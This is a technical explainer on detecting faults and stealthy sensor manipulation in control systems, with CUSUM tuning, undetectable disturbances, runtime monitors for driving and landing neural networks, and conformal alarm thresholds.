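This handles any number of sensors with one sum. The bias *b* has to be larger than *m*, the normal mean of *zₖ*. The threshold is then chosen by approximating the sum as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between a finite number of levels, and calculating how long it takes to reach the highest level. However, squaring discards the sign of the residual, and a shift of 0.25 standard deviations raises the mean of *zₖ* only from 1 to 1.06. The run lengths in the table apply to the version that keeps the sign, which is the better choice for a single sensor that may be drifting slowly.

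### A level sensor that drifts

Suppose the tank's level sensor suddenly starts to read 100 mm too high. The first residual averages 100 mm, or five standard deviations, and is very likely to trigger an alarm. But the filter then moves its estimate towards the false readings, so the average residual shrinks at each step:

$$r_{k+1}=(1-L)\,r_k$$

With *L* = 0.1, the difference between the readings and the estimate falls to 35 mm after ten seconds and 4 mm after thirty. From then on the two agree, but both are 100 mm wrong. If the operator dismissed the first alarm as a glitch, the monitor may not raise another.

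This happens because the level is a running sum of inflow minus outflow, so the model determines how the level changes but not where it started. A tank with 0.6 m of water and a sensor offset of 100 mm gives the same readings as a tank with 0.7 m and an accurate sensor. In a tank that drains by gravity, the outflow increases with the level, which gives the detector a little information about the true level. If such a tank loses 1% of any excess level per second, about 9% of the offset stays in the residual permanently.

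Smaller offsets may trigger no alarm. The table's figure of about ten readings for a CUSUM to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation assumes that the shift lasts. An offset of 20 mm shifts the first residual by 1 standard deviation, but that shift halves within seven readings. Ignoring noise, it adds at most 1.7 to the sum, which is below a threshold of 5.

A slow drift is more dangerous because the error keeps growing. If the sensor drifts by 0.5 mm/s, the average residual settles at the drift per step divided by the gain, instead of returning to zero. Here that is 0.5/0.1 = 5 mm, or a quarter of a standard deviation. After ten minutes the sensor is off by 0.3 m, but the average residual is still 5 mm.

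Whether a CUSUM catches this in time depends on its tuning. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours and *κ* = 0.5, the average delay is over four hours. If the engineer expects such a drift, sets *κ* to 0.125 and raises *h* to keep the same false-alarm rate, the delay drops to about six minutes, by which time the sensor is off by 0.18 m. A slower drift builds up a larger error before it is detected. At 0.05 mm/s, even a CUSUM tuned for that drift needs about six hours, and by then the error exceeds 1 m.

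The alarm also does not identify the cause. A sensor that drifts downwards by 0.5 mm/s and a leak that lowers the water by 0.5 mm/s both produce an average residual of −5 mm. The error in the estimated level is only 5 mm with the leak, but it grows every minute with the drift.

### Disturbances that leave no trace

The constant offset is an example of a general limit. For linear systems without noise, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013) worked out exactly which disturbances no detector can find. Write *y*(*x*, *d*, *k*) for the reading at step *k* when the system starts in state *x* with disturbance *d*. The disturbance is undetectable if there are two starting states *x₁* and *x₂* for which

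$$y(x_1,d,k)=y(x_2,0,k)\quad\text{for all }k$$

The disturbed system gives the same readings as a healthy system that started from a different state. For the offset, *x₁* is a level of 0.6 m and *x₂* a level of 0.7 m. Because the system is linear, subtracting the two sides shows that the disturbance, started from the difference *x₁* − *x₂*, produces no output. Control engineers call such hidden motion the zero dynamics, and Murguia and Ruths use this term to summarise the result.

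A disturbance of this kind can also come from the plant itself. For example, two connected tanks may stand on one scale that measures their total weight. If the valve between them sticks open, water runs into the lower tank, but the scale's reading does not change until that tank overflows. No threshold or test can detect the fault before then, because the readings contain no information about it.

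The drifting sensor does not meet this condition. In a tank without noise, a reading that creeps upwards while both valves are shut would reveal the drift at once. Only noise hides it, and for how long depends on how different the disturbed readings are from normal ones in a statistical sense. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *q* is the probability density of the readings in normal operation and *p* their density under the disturbance, it is

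$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(r)\,\ln\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}\,dr$$

This is the average evidence each reading provides for the disturbance. For normal noise and a shift of *μ* standard deviations, it equals *μ*²/2. A shift of 0.25 therefore provides a sixteenth of the evidence that a shift of 1 does, so a detector needs roughly sixteen times as many readings. The delays calculated above, 28 s and six minutes, differ by a factor of 13.

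Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) used this divergence to bound how far a disturbance can push the state estimate from its proper value while remaining hard to distinguish from noise. The bound holds for any detection procedure, so a better test on the same readings can come closer to the bound but cannot improve on it. An engineer who needs a tighter limit has to change the readings, the model or the plant.

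Griffioen and colleagues point out that if an attacker controls every sensor and actuator and knows the plant, the reported data can have exactly the same probability distribution as in normal operation. The divergence is then zero whatever happens to the plant, so anyone claiming safety against deliberate manipulation has to name at least one component that the attacker cannot tamper with.

### Measuring the harm a detector allows

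If some disturbances always escape detection, the percentage of test cases caught is a poor measure of a detector. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, using a room-sized, six-stage water-treatment plant. One stage doses the water with acid to keep its pH between about 6.95 and 7.05. Below a pH of 5, the water damages the filter membranes and pipes. The researchers falsified signals in this stage in several ways, and a simple linear model with a CUSUM detected every attempt, so a conventional evaluation would have reported a detection rate of 100%.

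They considered this result nearly worthless because they had chosen the test cases without regard to the detector. An adversary who knows the model and the threshold will choose an attack that stays below the threshold, and will adapt if the defender lowers it. The detection rate against such an adversary is zero at every threshold, so a ROC curve is uninformative.

They instead measure how much harm can occur without an alarm. The defender picks a quantity that matters for safety, such as the pH or the level in a tank, and calculates the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected manipulation could cause. A graph plots this deviation against the average time between false alarms, with one point for each alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the possible harm but makes false alarms more frequent. The better of two detectors allows less harm at the same false-alarm rate.

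The researchers applied this to a tank that follows the running-sum model above. The controller shuts the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so water spills if the sensor reads more than 0.3 m too low at that point. They compared a single-reading test with a CUSUM in 20 undetected manipulations lasting 40 minutes on average. With the single-reading test, large amounts of water could spill unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. With the CUSUM, they could choose a threshold that prevented any spill and gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

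Memory makes the difference because a single-reading test accepts a residual just under the threshold indefinitely, while a CUSUM accepts a large residual briefly but raises an alarm if the residual's average size exceeds the allowance over a long period. The same ranking appeared in data from a working water facility in the United States and, except at extremely low thresholds, in a simulated power grid. Most of the earlier studies that the researchers surveyed had nevertheless used tests without memory.

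The figure of 170 minutes is uncertain because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, which means about three false alarms. If false alarms occur at random, a count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from 55 minutes to 13 hours. One false alarm every 170 minutes is more than eight a day for a single tank. The US facility had over 100 controllers, and if each had one such detector, operators would face a false alarm about every two minutes.

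No single setting gave reliable measurements of both false alarms and harm. Recordings from the working facility were best for counting false alarms, but nobody could manipulate the plant to measure harm. In the testbed, the researchers could falsify sensor readings, but switching the pumps rapidly on and off would have destroyed them. They had to use simulation to study manipulated actuators, and false-alarm rates are least trustworthy in simulation.

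### Better models and additional measurements

A more accurate model makes the normal residuals smaller, so the detector can use a lower threshold. Urbina and colleagues compared a linear model with two nonlinear ones in the pH stage. An undetected manipulation could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes with the linear model or the simpler nonlinear model. With the more complex nonlinear model it took over five minutes, which gave the operator about two more minutes. No model prevented the damage, and all were compared at settings that produced false alarms at least every few minutes.

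Models that connect several signals also help. In the US facility, the researchers found 4,310 pairs of signals with highly significant correlations. Predicting a signal from both its own past and that of a closely correlated signal reduced the scope for undetected errors compared with using its own past alone, provided that only one of the two signals was false. The two-sensor example showed the same effect, as the covariance made a modest disagreement clearly anomalous.

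For the tank, the most direct solution is a second level sensor. The model cannot distinguish a sensor offset from a different true level, but comparing the reading with that of a working second sensor can. If both sensors have noise of 19 mm, their difference has a standard deviation of 27 mm. An offset of 100 mm in one of them shifts the difference by 3.7 standard deviations for as long as the fault lasts, because no filter absorbs it. Identifying the faulty sensor requires a third. The difference also stays near zero if both sensors fail in the same way, for example because foam on the surface affects them equally. A float switch just below the rim works on a different principle and would catch that case too.

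Estimation methods that combine many sensors can tolerate false readings from some of them. Griffioen and colleagues stress that each of these methods depends on some part of the system that can still be trusted, in this case the sensors that remain correct. Redundancy no longer helps when more sensors fail than the software allows for, as happened on the Boeing 777 near Perth.

Another approach looks for patterns in residuals that are individually too small to raise an alarm. Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, record only whether *zₖ* lies above or below a reference value such as its median. In normal operation, each outcome occurs at random with a known probability. If one dominates, a running count reaches its limit more often than expected, and the detector raises an alarm. They combined this detector with a CUSUM because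 counting signs does not limit the size of an error, and tested the combination in simulations of a ground vehicle. It catches errors with a pattern, but would miss a disturbance that reproduces the normal noise exactly.

Detectors can also probe the plant. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands, and the detector checks that the signal reappears in the measurements. Old recordings played back in place of live data will not contain it. However, the signal constantly disturbs the process. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) warn that a signal strong enough to be reliable may degrade control more than is acceptable in a safety-critical plant.

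### Limiting the harm when detection fails

The choice of controller affects how much damage an undetected disturbance can do. Urbina and colleagues studied this in a simulated power grid, where generators must keep the frequency close to 60 Hz while demand varies. They assumed that an adversary had taken over an actuator and had exact knowledge of future demand, which no real adversary could have.

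A proportional controller reacts only to the present error. Under this controller, a manipulated actuator could hold the frequency well away from 60 Hz indefinitely without triggering an alarm. A proportional-integral controller also reacts to the accumulated past error, so its correction grows as long as the deviation persists. The detector's model predicts the effect of this correction, so a manipulation that kept opposing it would produce a large residual. To remain undetected, the manipulation had to shrink to zero, and the frequency returned to 60 Hz.

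The improvement applies to lasting deviations. Temporary ones could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators beyond repair. Not every generator can switch to the better controller, because several of these controllers acting in parallel can destabilise the grid. Integral control also doesn't protect against false sensor readings, because it drives the reported value to the target, whatever the true value is.

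The model mattered more than the test in these simulations. Linear state-space models, which use the commands as well as the measurements, reduced the largest undetected frequency deviation by about a factor of ten compared with autoregressive models. Many studies of power grids estimate the state from one set of simultaneous measurements and leave out the model's equation for how the state changes. False measurements that match some other possible state of the grid then leave no residual, just as an offset in the tank looks like a different level. Including the dynamics at least limits how fast the grid can appear to move between states.

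Operators can also act on the possibility of an undetected disturbance without evidence of one. Azzam and colleagues describe a chemical reactor whose level readings slowly become false. The reactor overflows 34 hours after the error begins, and the chi-squared test never raises an alarm. Their system calculates, from the plant's present state, whether a disturbance that stays below the detector's threshold could take the plant into an unsafe region, and how close the plant already is to that region. The calculation uses reachable sets, which contain all the states the modelled system could enter. If the danger is too great, the operator gets a warning and can collect more data or move the plant to a safer operating point. The warning can occur when nothing is wrong, and the calculation depends on a linear model that somebody has to build and maintain for each plant.

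Griffioen and colleagues turn the same idea into a time limit. They calculate a conservative bound on how long a system can be under an undetectable disturbance and still remain safe with a chosen probability. The operator has to restore trustworthy operation within that time, for instance by regularly reloading the control software from a protected copy. In a simple version for the tank, if an undetected error can grow by at most 0.5 mm/s and the margin is 0.3 m, someone has to check the level against an independent measurement at least every ten minutes. In practice the interval must be shorter, because closing the inlet also takes time.

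## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely errors in learned components

The water tank detectors compare each reading with the value that a physical model predicts, but nobody can write an equation that predicts a camera image. Even a small image, 66 by 200 pixels in three colours, consists of 39,600 numbers that change with every shadow and passing lorry. The output of a neural network is just as hard to check. If the network reports an empty road, only a second perception system could show that it is wrong, and that system is usually another neural network with its own weaknesses.

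Monitors for learned components therefore need a substitute for the residual. Many flag out-of-distribution inputs by measuring how far each input lies from the network's training images. Others directly estimate how likely the network is to be wrong. Distance from the training images can be a poor guide to the likelihood of error, although researchers have often used it as one.

### Four ways to compute a score

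Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers train it on images from normal driving, so it learns a compression that works for such images. If *x* is the image and *x′* the rebuilt version, each with *N* numbers, the score is the mean squared difference:

$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

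On a snowy road the compression works less well and the score rises.

Feature-space detectors measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. Features are the values in the monitored network's inner layers, and they describe an image's content better than the raw pixels do. The Mahalanobis distance uses the same formula as the chi-squared test, with features in place of residuals. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to, say, the fifth-closest training image. A box monitor stores the smallest and largest value of each feature across the training images and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside that range.

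Measuring disagreement among models requires an ensemble, a set of networks that learned the same task from different random starting points. Suppose three networks propose steering angles of 4°, 5° and 6° for one image and −6°, 5° and 16° for another. The car would steer at the average of 5° both times, but the variance is 0.7 in the first case and 81 in the second. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running it repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off. However, networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer, just as foam on the water can cause errors in two level sensors at once.

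To build a failure classifier, engineers run the network on labelled images, mark each one on which it fails, and train a second model to predict the mark. This method needs recorded failures, and the classifier may not recognise a kind of failure that is not among them.

The score that takes the least computation is the network's confidence in its answer, but this confidence is often high when the answer is wrong.

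### SelfOracle and its false-alarm rate

SelfOracle, which later studies of driving monitors use as a baseline, applies reconstruction error to a simulated car. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how they drove ten laps on each of three tracks in normal conditions and trained several autoencoders on the images. They then needed an alarm threshold. Reconstruction errors are sums of squares, so they are always positive and have a long upper tail. A gamma distribution has this shape:

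$$f(e)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,e^{\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta e)$$

Here *e* is the reconstruction error, and *α* and *β* are the values that best fit the recorded errors. The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate *ε* and sets the threshold so that an error drawn from the fitted distribution exceeds it with probability *ε*. In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 15, which puts the threshold at 1.46 times the average error for *ε* = 5% and at 1.70 times for *ε* = 1%. While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the last few errors and compares that average with the threshold, so that a single odd frame does not set off an alarm.

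The test consisted of 72 simulations of two laps each, covering three lane-keeping networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was normal. The others were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. A failure meant that the car left the road or hit something. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it fell in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The best results came from a variational autoencoder, a type that learns a probability distribution over its codes:

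| Chosen rate *ε* | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

In their introduction, Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but no setting in their results achieved both. It predicted 77% at the 5% threshold, where the measured false-alarm rate was 4.6%, and only 56% at the 1% threshold. A safety claim that cites SelfOracle should use prediction and false-alarm rates from the same threshold.

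These percentages refer to three-second windows, so 4.6% means roughly 50 false alarms an hour and 0.2% means two or three. In changed conditions at the 5% threshold, 405 alarms were correct and 1,027 were false, even though crashes were far more common in these runs than on real roads.

The weather in the tests may explain the reported warning time of up to 6 s. Performance hardly fell when the researchers required earlier alarms. They suspected this was because the rain, snow and fog built up gradually, so the images looked unusual long before any crash. SelfOracle may therefore have been detecting bad weather rather than an approaching failure. If the driving network handled rain well, the same score would produce mostly false alarms.

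The choice of threshold mattered as much as the score. One of the other detectors, an LSTM that predicts each image from the preceding ones, ranked dangerous windows above safe ones about as well as the variational autoencoder did. At its 5% threshold, it raised no false alarms in normal driving but predicted only 10% of failures, because the fitted distribution had put the threshold much too high. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting the threshold from recorded scores without assuming a shape for their distribution.

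### Monitors based on uncertainty

SelfOracle's autoencoder shares only its training images with the driving network, so it gives a badly trained network the same score as a good one. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) makes this criticism and tests ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout instead. The researchers ran more than 70 simulations in the same simulator, with more than 250 failures. Some failures came from weather and darkness, and others from faults the researchers had put into the networks.

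They report that the uncertainty monitors detected 6–15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a monitor that uses maps of the image regions a network responds to. Ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with few enough networks to run in real time. By the 3/*n* rule, the strength of the false-alarm result depends on how many normal windows the test contained.

The best method had an F₃ score of 94%. With precision *P* and recall *R*, this score is

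$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

and it gives recall much more weight. A value of 94% can mean that a monitor catches 93% of failures without a false alarm, or that it catches every failure but 39% of its alarms are false. Anyone comparing monitors by F₃ should ask for precision and recall separately.

An ensemble needs extra memory and computing time for every member. MarMot, which Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) present in *MARMOT*, needs only one additional run of the driving network. It alters the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering. If the image is mirrored left to right, for example, the steering angle should change sign, so the score is

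$$u=|s(x)+s(\text{mirrored }x)|$$

where *s* is the steering angle. Other versions darken or blur the image slightly, which should leave the angle almost unchanged.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a small physical car and in simulation. Internal anomalies came from faulty networks, such as one trained on wrong labels, and MarMot detected up to 100% of them on the physical car and 88% in simulation. For external anomalies such as fog, it detected at most 65% and 54%, respectively. MarMot performed as well as or better than SelfOracle, ensembles and dropout in these tests, so the advantage of ensembles over monitors that need less computation may depend on the test. Ayerdi and colleagues also found that the scores of some monitors fitted no standard distribution, so SelfOracle's method of setting a threshold would not work for them.

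A network can pass the mirror test and still steer wrongly. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead scores exactly zero, but its car would leave the road at the first bend.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A network may handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make this the main argument of *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs on which its answer matches the true answer Ω(*x*):

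$$D_f=\{x: f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

A safety monitor should reject inputs outside this set, whether or not they resemble the training data.

It is also hard to say when an input becomes unfamiliar. One of their networks classified about 94% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Brightening the photographs by a factor of two reduced its accuracy to 80%, and factors of three and four reduced it to 55% and 38%. A monitor that rejects every photograph brightened by a factor of two discards four correct answers for each wrong one, while a monitor that accepts them all lets through about three times as many errors as on ordinary photographs.

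Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector so that they could test the objection without the flaws of existing detectors affecting the results. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar images and tested two network designs on every pairing, for 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes that an attacker might make to deceive the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could flag exactly those and count how many of the network's errors this caught.

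In tests with new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median scenario, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. New kinds of object should be the easiest case, because the network cannot classify them correctly. The detector did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The figure of 7% makes the detector look better than it would in normal driving, because such benchmarks contain far more unfamiliar images than a car would normally encounter. If a network that is 93.7% accurate on familiar images is tested on 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel images, it gets 630 of the familiar images and all the novel ones wrong. A perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of those errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images are novel, the network gets about 624 of the familiar images wrong, and the same detector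 would catch 14% of all errors.

The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and obtained different rankings depending on whether they counted unfamiliar images or errors. A box monitor was clearly the most cautious when they counted errors, but not when they counted unfamiliar images. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these often had unusual features that enlarged the boxes. They also found that leaving such images out when fitting the box monitor raised its average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, with little change in precision.

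### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

A learned component can make errors for different reasons, and each may call for its own monitor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a system that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the intended operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers trained it.

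In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) assign a type of monitor to each of these problems. The first checks the operating conditions, the second checks whether the input resembles the training data, and the third looks for signs of error in the network's features or outputs. Many methods that their inventors call out-of-distribution detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, belong to the third type because they use the network's features.

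The researchers tried all three on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, for example that it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and that its roll was at most 10°. The second measured brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the number of edges in each image, and rejected extreme values. The third was a box monitor fitted using only correct detections.

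The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not encountered in training. An error meant a missed runway, a false detection, or a box that overlapped the true box by less than 70%. The table gives percentages of all images. Its last column is a calculation of how many errors would be caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
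|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Signs of error (box) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors halved the number of undetected errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement one another. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same share at random would have done almost as well. Only the box monitor was much better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the check on operating conditions, which is meant to keep the system within the conditions covered by engineers' claims about it. Preventing errors is only one reason to do that.

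The researchers then corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs left no undetected errors in several cases, but mostly by rejecting everything. At the highest brightness it rejected every image, including the 39.5% that the network had handled correctly. It was also unreliable across corruptions. Under a medium level of one type of blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught failures amounting to only 6.0% of all images. The box monitor did badly on heavy noise, where the network failed on 81.6% of images and the monitor caught failures amounting to 4.7% of all images. Noise disturbs the features that this monitor uses. Dario and colleagues consider the current rate of wrong rejections too high for safety-critical use.

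### What normal examples alone can teach

Some neural networks, called deep generative models, learn the probability distribution of their training images and can estimate the probability density of a new one. A detector that flags images with low density can miss unfamiliar images, because these models sometimes assign them high density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on. They found the same effect with several types of model and several pairs of datasets.

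The reason is easiest to understand in a simplified case. Suppose an image consists of *d* independent numbers, and the model has correctly learned that each has mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. If unfamiliar images have the same mean but variance *s*², their average log density under the model is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln p(x)]=-\frac{d}{2}\left(\ln 2\pi+s^2\right)$$

This increases as *s*² decreases, so images that vary less than the training data look more probable than the training data. A uniform grey image, with every number equal to 0, has the highest density, although no training image resembles it. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar relation in their datasets, where the photographs of house numbers had roughly the same average as the other photographs but varied less.

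A detector could also flag suspiciously high densities. That would catch the grey image, but unfamiliar images with densities in the normal range would still pass.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked more generally whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They consider the task learnable if the learned detector's error approaches that of the best detector in the chosen family as the number of normal training examples grows. This must hold for every combination of normal and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

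One of their impossibility results applies when the same image can be either normal or unfamiliar. Let *p*(*x*) be how often image *x* occurs among normal inputs, *q*(*x*) how often it occurs among unfamiliar ones, and *π* the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The best decision is to flag *x* when

$$\pi\,q(x)>(1-\pi)\,p(x)$$

Suppose a certain kind of hazy image makes up 1% of normal inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the detector should flag these images, because unfamiliar hazy images make up 5% of all inputs and normal ones only 0.5%. If only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, it should not flag them, because the shares are then 0.1% and 0.99%. The normal training data are identical in both situations, so an algorithm that learns only from them must produce the same detector for both, and that detector will be wrong in one.

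Learning can be impossible even without such overlap, for example if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors has limited capacity. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, normal and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the family of detectors is rich enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so this result gives little practical reassurance.

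The theory rules out a detector that learns from normal data alone and is guaranteed to work on every kind of unfamiliar input. Detectors for particular changes, such as fog or a blurred lens, are still possible, and engineers can test them on those changes. The result about house numbers is narrower because it concerns only probability density, not the other scores. Neither result shows how often a network will be wrong on a given input. A supplier who claims that a monitor detects "unknown" conditions should therefore name the conditions it was tested on.

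### Learning from past failures

A failure classifier is trained on examples of both success and failure, so the limits of learning only from normal data do not apply to it directly. The right choice of inputs is less obvious. Many researchers give it the network's internal features, assuming these contain signs of failure that the output lacks.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested that assumption in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They trained small classifiers to predict failures of two driving networks. LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes from camera images, and it counted as failing when the lanes it found were off by more than 0.5 m on average. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and it counted as failing when the plan differed from the path a human driver had taken by more than 2 m on average. For each network, they compared a classifier that received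 internal features with one that received only information available outside the network. The outside information was the predicted lanes for LaneSegNet, and the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path for VAD.

The values below are areas under the ROC curve. Each is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5.

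| Information given to the classifier | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outside information | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The classifiers without internal access did better, and adding internal features to them brought no statistically clear improvement. A weak baseline can hide this result. In a related VAD test that also counted collisions as failures, the internal features scored 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's motion with the command and 0.815 for the planned path with the command. Internal access would have looked valuable against either of those baselines, but motion, path and command together scored 0.900.

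The same test supports the objection to measuring unfamiliarity. In VAD, unusual internal image features indicated errors no better or barely better than guessing, with scores of 0.500 and 0.526. The best such score for LaneSegNet was 0.729, so unfamiliarity can give some information about errors, depending on the network.

The VAD result may be circular because the planned path is part of the definition of failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for plans that touched the edge of the road where the human driver had not. Even without a map, the outside classifier scored 0.818, against 0.780 for internal features. For plans that came within 1 m of another road user, both scored about 0.70. These two outcomes are closer to real danger than disagreement with a human driver is, and all the classifiers scored lower on them.

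A weak monitor can also have a high average score. For errors in the planned direction of travel, a classifier that received only the driving command scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every classifier performed close to chance. An engineer who needs warnings during turns should measure performance on turns alone.

The audit covers two networks and fairly simple classifiers, so it doesn't show that internal features are useless in general. The car never drove the planned paths, and the LaneSegNet score doesn't account for lanes that the network missed altogether. An engineer can still apply the method elsewhere by building the best possible monitor from the network's outputs and then checking whether access to internal features improves it.

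Monitors that read only a detector's outputs have more trouble with missed objects, because a detector that overlooks a pedestrian may return nothing to examine. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the internal features of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. The monitor converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. A small angle predicts that YOLOv8 found everyone in the image. The researchers trained the conversion on about 57,700 photographs, labeled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone.

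The design sensibly defaults to rejection. If an image makes either network's output arbitrary, the monitor will very likely reject it, because two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the images on which YOLOv8 had found everyone. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs without a monitor, and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, which is further evidence that unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of this kind of error. But those three detectors had no labelled failures to learn from, so part of the difference may come from the labels rather than from the comparison with DINO.

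Even in the accepted images, YOLOv8 missed about one person in six. The new monitor's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar types of image. In bad weather, YOLOv8 found 71.4% of people in the images that the new monitor accepted, against 68.3% with the best of the three standard detectors. On sketches, it found 29.5% with the new monitor, fewer than with two of the standard detectors (32.7% and 34.1%). Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary photographs and didn't change it for these tests, so the 5% false-alarm rate may not hold there.

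## Setting alarm thresholds with conformal prediction

Every anomaly score, such as a reconstruction error or a feature distance, needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Setting that threshold by assuming a shape for the score distribution can give badly wrong results, as it did for one detector in the SelfOracle experiments. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by setting the threshold from the ranking of recorded scores.

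### The procedure and its proof

Suppose an engineer wants at most a share *α* of normal runs to trigger an alarm. The engineer records *n* normal runs, separate from the detector's training data, gives each run one score, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when a new run scores above the threshold. With *n* = 99 and *α* = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

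The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the recorded and new runs would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top *n* + 1 − *k* places, so

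$$P(\text{false alarm})=\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

In the example this is 5/100, or exactly 5%. Ties can only lower it. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on how good the detector is.

With too few runs, the formula gives a rank above *n*, so there is no finite threshold. For *α* = 5%, the engineer needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest recorded score.

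### An average over calibration sets

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. If the recorded set contains unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the monitor's false alarm rate will be above 5% for as long as it uses that threshold.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for independent runs. Replace each recorded score by the share of all normal runs that would score higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the monitor's true false-alarm rate is the fifth smallest of 99 such numbers. It follows a beta distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation

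$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{101}}\approx0.022$$

The true rate therefore varies by about 2.2 percentage points between calibration sets. It exceeds 5% for 44% of them and 10% for about one in forty. Four times as many runs would halve this variation.

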